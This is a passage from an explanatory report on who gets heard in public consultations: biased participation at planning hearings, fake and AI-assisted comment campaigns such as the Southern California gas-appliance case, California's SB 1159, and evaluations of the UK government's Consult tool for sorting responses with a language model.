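Weights give the finest control, but members can't judge a number like 1.5 without seeing its effects. It would be better to show them a range of computed plans and ask which they prefer. An analyst could then infer the weights from their choices. In the snowplough example, choosing to clear School Lane first means only that its weight is above 1.5, and the analyst should report that range without inventing a precise figure.

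An assembly could therefore agree on its principles, set a few limits, and then choose among the plans that meet them. The public body would adopt the result or explain publicly why it had not, as the Irish government must do in parliament when an assembly reports. The public body would also need to set a date for calling a new assembly, because the solver will keep applying the old weights even after the town has changed.

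## Public hearings and comment campaigns: who speaks most

Citizens' assemblies choose participants by lottery, but most public bodies rely on hearings where anyone can speak and comment periods when anyone can write in. People with free time, a strong interest or professional help are more likely to use these channels. If an agency used their comments to set the weights of an optimization system, it would build that imbalance into the plan.

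### Speakers at Massachusetts planning meetings

Massachusetts requires public bodies to summarize their discussions in minutes, and most towns around Boston include the name and address of every resident who speaks. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) collected minutes from planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns for 2015 to 2017. They recorded each comment on proposals to build more than one home and whether the speaker was for, against or neutral. They then matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers (83 percent) to the state's voter file, using a program that tolerates small differences in names and addresses.

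The table compares them with the other 1.6 million registered voters in those towns.

| | Speakers | Other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at the same address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections in which they voted | 50% | 27% |

The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who spoke in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39 percent of the town but only 22 percent of the speakers, so owners were about 2.3 times as likely to speak as renters.

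Across all the towns, 63 percent of comments opposed the proposed housing and 15 percent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 percent of voters in these places voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Even in Cambridge, where 80 percent voted to keep the law, only 40 percent of comments supported new housing.

The referendum is a useful but imperfect benchmark for judging a claim of capture. It took place at least five years before the meetings, and people can support housing in general while opposing the building next door, much as with Boston's school start times. The gap may therefore come partly from who spoke and partly from the question they were answering.

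Among the speakers, neither age nor sex predicted opposition. Einstein and colleagues attribute the opposition mainly to incentives. The burdens of a new building fall on a few neighbours, while the benefits are spread thinly over a whole region, and some of the people who would live there still live in another town. Notice rules probably add to the imbalance. Towns must post notice of a hearing at the town hall and publish it in a newspaper, but letters go to nearby owners on the tax list, so a tenant across the road may not get one.

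Many speakers also had professional skills or money to spend on their case. Engineers criticized developers' calculations, and others cited specific zoning rules. One man had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. Some of this information is useful to a board, which may not know that a particular street already floods. But a tenant who has a good argument and no engineer to support it may sound less convincing.

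Einstein and colleagues believe these meetings contribute to the housing shortage. Their data show that what the boards heard differed greatly from how the public had voted, but proving capture would also require evidence that the comments changed the boards' decisions.

### The same meetings online

When the pandemic moved these meetings online in 2020, residents could take part without travelling or finding a babysitter. In *Still Muted* (2021), Einstein, Glick and colleagues repeated the analysis for March to September 2020, matching 798 speakers in 76 of the towns to voter and property records.

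Online speakers were still more likely than voters in general to be homeowners (by 25 percentage points), over 50 (by 22 points) and white (by 13 points). Support for new housing was 13 percent online, compared with 14 or 15 percent in person, and online opposition was 61 percent.

The pandemic made this a hard test for online meetings because it put extra pressure on renters, Black and Hispanic residents and parents of young children, who might have taken part more in a normal year. Still, the result suggests that travel and childcare are not the main reasons people stay away. Online meetings can still last three hours, and the researchers think that residents also need someone to mobilize them and a reason to believe that speaking will matter.

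This evidence does not prove that public meetings are a bad idea everywhere. Katherine Levine Einstein told Governing that the pattern also holds in less affluent communities. She also said that her team does not oppose community meetings in all contexts and lacks the data to do so. Some scholars fear that cutting back hearings would deprive poor neighbourhoods of one of their few ways to fight harmful projects.

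### Business comments and the count of comments

Written comments have a similar imbalance. Before a US federal agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes the agencies then made. More than half of the comments came from businesses and their associations. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency for other groups.

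This study comes closer to evidence of capture than the housing study because it looks at outcomes, but it can't show why the agencies agreed with businesses. A company may know better than anyone what a rule would cost, and an agency should take that knowledge into account. But explaining it in a comment takes staff and lawyers, which patients or tenants rarely have.

These rules drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so the businesses did not win by sheer numbers. Marcum and Paine point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that federal rulemaking law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. What matters legally is the substance of the arguments. Both used to handle public comments in government, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments with useful information.

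High comment totals attract attention, which gives campaigns a reason to inflate them, and they can do so without language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, which supported the repeal, and one college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

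Until September 2026, inflating the federal count was even easier. Someone who attached a file to a comment on the government's website could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on a docket with 310 comments, which showed more than a million the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the website removed the question about how many people a comment represented on 4 September.

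### The campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for manufacturers, reaching 90 percent electric by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases.

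More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived beforehand. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the story. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

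The agency tried to find out whether the named senders had written or authorized the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

Those three replies are serious evidence that the campaign used some names without permission, but they give little indication of how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing of their letters could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. The five were probably not typical, since someone who discovers a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who clicked a button months ago and forgot.

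Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. A platform that sends letters for its users could produce this suspicious pattern without forging anything. The agency told Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that it found the emails suspect after reviewing their language patterns and metadata, but it did not conclude that AI had written them.

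CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region. If each sender wrote once, 20,000 messages would mean a response rate of about 4 percent, which is possible for a determined campaign. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this case, though it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial and wants a formal investigation.

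It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said they made "a massive difference", although consultants have an interest in saying so. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge them in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The vote was 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed it, and even a modest influence could have been decisive.

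The board sent the rules back to a committee and has not announced a date for reconsidering them. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An "astroturf" campaign imitates grassroots support.

As the story spread, people told it with more certainty than the evidence supported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill that followed, reproduces a letter from associations of cities and counties. The associations claim that a consultant used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted, in fact three, knew nothing about them.

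### Other campaigns, and California's new law

Similar complaints have come from several places. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments against air-quality rules said in 2026 that they had never sent them. The campaign had used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. In North Carolina, where CiviClick was also involved, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. None of these reports establishes that a language model wrote the messages.

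California's SB 1159 passed its final roll calls 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) clarifies that an AI system is not a member of the public under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. It also prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would.

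The law would not settle the Southern California case. Its new ban applies only to forgery with AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it would not cover the forged names, though other fraud laws might. And if a campaign persuades 20,000 real people to send one AI-written letter each, each person seems to stay within the limit. Because the law targets impersonation, a well-funded campaign would keep its advantage.

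### What language models change for writers and campaigns

A language model can turn a tenant's rough notes, perhaps in another language, into a clear comment that cites the right rule. The California committee notes that such help may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. A couple in Kent, England, built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan for a nearby building. It scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches in minutes.

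There is some evidence that AI writing help works. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied more than 820,000 consumer complaints about financial companies sent to a US government agency. Complaints that a detection program classed as probably AI-written led to relief, such as a refund, more often than others. People who use AI may differ in other ways, but AI editing also made complaints more persuasive in the researchers' experiments. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI use in such complaints was slightly higher in areas with less education, an encouraging sign that the tools are reaching people who find formal writing hard.

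In the best experiment on mass messages, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 US state legislators in 2020. The legislators did not know whether a person or the language model GPT-3 had written them. On three issues, the response rates were indistinguishable. On the other three, legislators answered the AI-written emails about two percentage points less often. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so that small difference has probably shrunk or disappeared. The experiment measured only replies, so it doesn't show whether the emails changed any votes.

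No experiment cited here measures both effects in the same public decision, so weighing them against each other is a matter of judgement. Officials used to recognize a form letter by its repeated wording and could treat a thousand copies as one argument. A campaign can now use a language model to write a thousand different versions, which removes that clue. A tenant who uses the same model still sends one comment. The campaign therefore gains far more than the tenant if officials count messages, though the tenant may gain more if they weigh arguments.

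Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that commenting has always required some effort, which helps officials see what matters to people. The Massachusetts data suggest that effort is a poor measure of this, because it also reflects who has a free evening, who received a letter and who owns a house. But the online meetings suggest that making participation easier does not alone bring in many new people. Objector could make the imbalance worse for housing, because it makes objecting easier while future residents still don't know there is a plan to support.

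### Four remedies and their costs

Identity checks address forged names directly. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. A confirmation link would be easy to add, but it proves only that somebody controls an email address. Community engagement specialist Kelly Hickler suggests asking for a ZIP code, which residents can easily provide, though so can anyone with a mailing list. Stronger checks reduce commenters' privacy. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed SB 1159, notes that Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias, and someone complaining about a landlord or the police may need one.

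Checking afterwards is worse, because if the agency had counted only the people who confirmed their emails, it would have kept 2 of the 172 and thrown out many comments that may have been genuine. Detecting AI does not solve the problem either. According to the California committee, the detection tools that state law requires AI companies to provide cover audio, images and video, so they would not help with emailed text. Even a perfect text detector would flag a person who used AI to write in a second language and miss a forgery typed by hand.

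Another option is to count people instead of messages. This stops one person from gaining votes through repetition, as a user of the maternal health system can by splitting a wish into clauses. It would have changed little in Massachusetts, where speakers made 1.3 comments each on average. Even if every repeat comment came from an opponent, removing them all would still leave about half of the speakers against new housing and a fifth in favour. Counting people also requires an identity check. The federal website counted people without one by asking how many people a file represented, which made the total meaningless.

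Weighting gives more influence to speakers from underrepresented groups. To match Arlington's population, each renter would count 0.39/0.22, or 1.77 times, and each owner 0.61/0.78, or 0.78 times. The town would have to ask speakers for personal information and decide which characteristics to use. About 19 renters would also represent all the others, so a campaign could gain a lot of influence by recruiting a few more renters to speak.

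Weighting also cannot correct for differences between the members of a group who attend meetings and those who don't. In the online meetings, Einstein and colleagues found that support for new housing was at most 21 percent in any category of home ownership, race, sex or party, including among renters. Weighting by any one of these characteristics would leave support at 21 percent or less, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest part.

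Active recruitment is the only one of the four that brings in people who would otherwise stay silent. Michael Hendrix of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that local leaders should go to the neighbourhoods instead of waiting for residents to come to them. A town could send staff to apartment buildings, pay people for their time or survey a random sample. These methods cost more than opening a Zoom meeting, and many people will still decline, as most of those invited to citizens' assemblies do. Officials would also choose whom to approach, so they could favour neighbourhoods likely to agree with them. To limit that, a town could publish its recruitment targets in advance and report afterwards which groups it failed to reach.

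On housing, even very thorough outreach within a town would miss people who want to move there but can't afford to. A regional survey could include them, but a town board that answers only to its own voters has little reason to pay for one.

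## The UK government's Consult tool: a language model reads the responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors have usually sorted the responses by hand, which can take months. The government's Incubator for AI has built Consult, a tool that uses a language model to do most of the sorting. Consult turns sentences into themes and counts, which is the first half of translating public comments into weights for an optimization system, although it doesn't set any weights itself. The government has published enough test results to show where people's meaning can get lost.

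### From raw answers to a table of themes

When people do this work by hand, they usually read a sample of the answers, draw up a list of themes, and then go through all the answers noting which themes each one contains. Consult builds its list from all the answers available. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes most of the steps, which use OpenAI's GPT-4o:

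1. The model adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the answers in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
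5. Officials edit the list and approve it.
6. The model goes back to each answer, assigns it any number of themes, including none, and gives a reason.
7. A dashboard shows the count for each theme and lets officials search the answers behind it.

Officials have the most influence at step 5. When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used Consult for its Pathways to Work consultation on disability benefits, officials added, changed, split and combined themes. According to the UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*, they also kept some less common themes they thought particularly important. Officials can also correct the model's labels after step 6, but how many they check varies between consultations.

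Because the themes are worded neutrally, people with opposite views can share one. For example, one person may want to protect "freedom of choice" while another thinks it is a poor excuse for advertising to children. The labels from step 2 record this difference, but readers of the final report will see it only if the labels appear next to the themes.

### The Scottish test

The first live test of Consult was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (Scottish Government) lists responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six expert reviewers divided the answers between them, checked the themes Consult had assigned to each one, and corrected any they disagreed with. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers left the themes unchanged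 for 60 percent of the answers.

The evaluation's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted with the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer wants A, B and C, the shares are 1 and 2/3. Their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower number, gives an F1 score of 0.8. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76.

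Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts, and that the corrections had a negligible effect on it. But in four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. In the question they used as an example, Consult counted 318 answers for theme A and 277 for theme B. After the reviewers' corrections, the counts were 250 for A and 329 for B, which made B the most common theme instead of A. An agency that used Consult's counts as weights would have put the two goals in the wrong order.

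Consult performed worst when an answer fitted none of the themes on its list. It used the label "Other", meant for such answers, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had wrongly recorded that the person gave no reason.

Some of those 793 labels were mistakes, and in other cases reviewers just wanted somewhere to put negative comments. When they looked again, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the points, but the tool and the officials had dropped them when shortening the list. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the first list more and changed it less.

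Checking an answer took a median of 23 seconds, and one official said the tool had "saved us a heck of a lot of time". Approving the themes was much harder work than the officials expected, and Makinson and colleagues say the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. They did not time a team doing the same job by hand, so the total time saved is unknown.

### Agreement with people who have seen the answer

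Later tests produced higher scores. The table includes the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales in 2025.

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DWP disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The DWP test was by far the largest, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other. The design of the test makes this result likely even if the tool makes mistakes, so it is weak evidence that Consult performs better than people.

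Both reviewers started from Consult's labels. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer's list has an F1 score of 0.8 against Consult's, but the reviewers' lists score 0.67 against each other because they share only A and B. Consult looks more reliable than either reviewer, although both thought it had missed a theme.

The two DWP figures also come from different phases of the test, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between them. Scores could change a lot from one phase to the next. On responses from a campaign website, for example, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in the first phase and about 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. The Incubator for AI calls these results encouraging but does not explain the increase.

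A fairer test would have people label the answers without seeing the tool's labels. The Department for Transport did this for a separate tool it built with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when people worked blind and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's labels. The two tests used different questions, so people's tendency to accept the labels they are shown may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to treat 0.816 as the upper end of what Consult can do.

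An early test of Consult itself supports the same conclusion. Two policy advisers and the tool each labelled the same answers, and a senior adviser decided what the right labels were. DSIT reports that the tool matched the senior adviser's labels 62 percent of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70 to 73 percent of the time. The tool took 3 minutes instead of 6 hours. Consult therefore seems slightly less accurate than a policy adviser, but it may well be good enough for finding the main themes of 50,000 answers.

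### Who gets a human reader

The Water Commission's call for evidence drew 50,114 responses, 96 percent of them through campaigns. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, the experts could have checked only about 3,400 answers in that time, a fraction of the total.

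Water companies, regulators and environmental groups often sent long documents that did not follow the questionnaire, and the Commission's policy experts analysed these individually (Independent Water Commission, 2025). This is sensible because a company's engineering evidence doesn't fit into a list of themes. But it also means that an organisation with the staff to write a long submission could have it read by an expert, while the forms filled in by members of the public were read mostly by a language model. Articulate groups could eventually use this difference to capture the process, although there is no evidence that it changed the Commission's recommendations.

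The DWP consultation received 47,983 replies, but only 14,763 of them answered the department's own questions, according to *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, from the claimants' advice site Benefits and Work. The consultation had not asked about a proposed rule that would have made a major disability benefit harder to get, so about 33,200 people answered surveys from other organisations instead. The department ran those replies through Consult with separate lists of themes. Consult could therefore analyse answers to questions the department had not asked, but only because campaign groups had asked them.

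### What happens to unusual opinions

A list of themes is a kind of summary, and language models' summaries tend to represent common opinions better than unusual ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on ten questions, such as whether government should provide basic health insurance. For each question, 300 Americans wrote their opinions and each model summarized them.

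To score the summaries, the researchers had 4,500 other people each write an opinion and rate how well a summary reflected it. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A second program turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and marked an opinion as a minority one if its list was far from those of its nearest neighbours.

The researchers measured bias as the average score of the other opinions minus the average score of the minority ones. Across all models and questions, this gap was 0.0364, and individual models ranged from 0.031 to 0.040. As a control, the researchers picked the same share of opinions at random and found a gap of 0.0011.

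The factor of 34 means chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but the gap is modest, at less than 4 points on a 100-point scale. The scoring model's predictions also had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and the model might give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains.

The program identified minority opinions by looking for unusual reasoning within each side of a debate, so a "minority" opinion could belong to someone on the winning side. One example came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary of how AI has changed people's lives can reasonably leave out.

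A second test asked people directly whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who said no, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The minority groups in the two tests shared fewer than 10 percent of their opinions, so two quite different definitions of a minority lead to a similar conclusion. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

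Consult should be less prone to this at step 6, where it labels every answer. The danger is earlier, when it merges topics, because a view missing from the list can't be used as a label later. The DWP evaluation offers limited reassurance. Reviewers found that 4.5 percent of answers made a point outside the listed themes, but the test of rankings left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers. If all 14,763 people answered a question, a theme at 4 percent would represent about 590 of them. The Department for Transport's tool addresses this with a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights".

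### Language, party and place in the queue

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied who is left out of summaries of European Parliament debates. They had five language models write summaries, tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary, and compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Speakers in the middle of a debate were often missing. The summaries were also less faithful to speeches in languages other than English, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others.

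Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no difference. Summarizing each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the bias against speeches in the middle of the debate, but the differences between parties and languages remained. That reduction is encouraging for Consult, which labels answers separately. The failed instruction suggests that adding a sentence to the prompt is not a reliable way to make a summary fair.

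The language result is about translation, so it can't show how a model treats someone writing English as a second language. DSIT says Consult's list of themes is robust to spelling and grammar mistakes, which helps, but second-language writing and dialect involve much more than spelling. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when the models had no other information about them. They studied judgements about speakers, not the sorting of opinions, but a public body should still test for a similar effect.

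In the DWP evaluation, reviewers changed Consult's labels for 27.0 percent of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6 percent of answers from people who did not. The similar rates are reassuring because the consultation was about disability benefits. Neither that evaluation nor the Scottish one compares first- and second-language writers.

### Does a theme table count as consideration?

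English courts use four tests for a fair consultation, which come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time to respond, and conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed the tests in *Moseley* in 2014.

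A minister doesn't have to read every response personally. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on briefings from officials. But it held that the law does not treat a minister as knowing everything officials know, so a briefing must include any point the minister is legally required to consider.

A count of themes can miss an important point that only one person raises. Suppose one nurse among 2,000 respondents explains that a proposed ban on a cosmetic treatment would also stop clinics from treating burn scars. The answer might go under "impact on businesses", "safety" or "Other", and a minister who saw only the ten most common themes would not learn of the problem. Failing to consider a single response properly can make a decision unlawful. In 2018 the High Court ruled against the closure of Wimbledon police station because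 the London mayor's policing office had not conscientiously considered a resident's response.

A theme table alone therefore probably does not meet the duty, whether a person or a model prepared it. When people analyse large consultations by hand, they sometimes cover only a sample of the responses. Consult processes every answer, so officials can at least search for the nurse's point if they think to look. The table could form part of a lawful process if officials also read widely in the answers, especially those under "Other", and told the minister about important points however few people made them. Officials should also give the counts less weight because campaigns can inflate them with AI-written comments.

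English courts do not appear to have ruled on a consultation in which a language model read the responses. DSIT acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider all responses, and says it is working on them with government lawyers. Under the Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles* (2018), departments should explain what responses they received and how these influenced the policy, and a table of counts can't explain that influence.

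### A transparency record without an appeal

DSIT describes Consult in an algorithmic transparency record, which UK central government departments have had to publish since 2024 for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. The record includes the model's name, the steps in the process, a summary of early tests and a list of risks. The Incubator for AI has also published the tool's code, including the prompts for each stage. Few public bodies disclose this much about how they read people's comments.

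The record, which dates from May 2025, is out of date. It describes Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users. The UK government has since reported that the tool has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments. In July 2026, demand exceeded capacity and teams had to join a waiting list, according to the government's *Consult* (2026). The government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

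According to the record, "No decisions are made by the tool, so no appeals process exists," and each department deals with complaints about how responses are handled. The tool does not decide the final policy, but assigning an answer to "No Reason Given" is a decision about what someone meant, and it affects what ministers see. People who answer a consultation cannot find out which themes the model assigned to their answers, whereas a patient waiting for lungs can calculate their score by hand and look for errors.

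### What a respondent would need

The first requirement is a published codebook, a list of themes with a definition and a few example answers for each. It should include the long list from step 4 and show which themes officials merged, dropped or added. In Scotland, this would have shown outsiders where most of the missing points went. Departments could publish the codebook without changing the tool, because officials already have both lists.

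Readers also need to be able to trace each theme to the responses behind it. Consult's dashboard lets officials do this, but respondents can't access it. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, produces public reports in which readers can click from a topic to individual claims and the quotations that support them. Before publishing a report like this, a government department would have to remove names and private details, which takes work when people write about their health. It could still give each respondent a private link to their own answer.

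Through that link, respondents could see the themes assigned to their answers and the model's reason for each, and report anything missing. A nurse who saw "impact on businesses" next to a comment about burn scars could correct the label before the minister decided. Respondents could correct only their own labels, and an official could review disputed cases. The main drawbacks are a delay of perhaps two weeks and the staff time needed to handle replies.

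Few people would use it, judging by how rarely HABERMOLT's users corrected their AI delegates. Confident writers would probably check more often than others, so corrections alone could make the counts less equal. A department should therefore also have people label a random sample of responses, plus extra responses from groups the model may misread, without seeing the model's labels. It should then publish the error rate for each theme. Respondents who never open the link would then benefit from the errors that others find.
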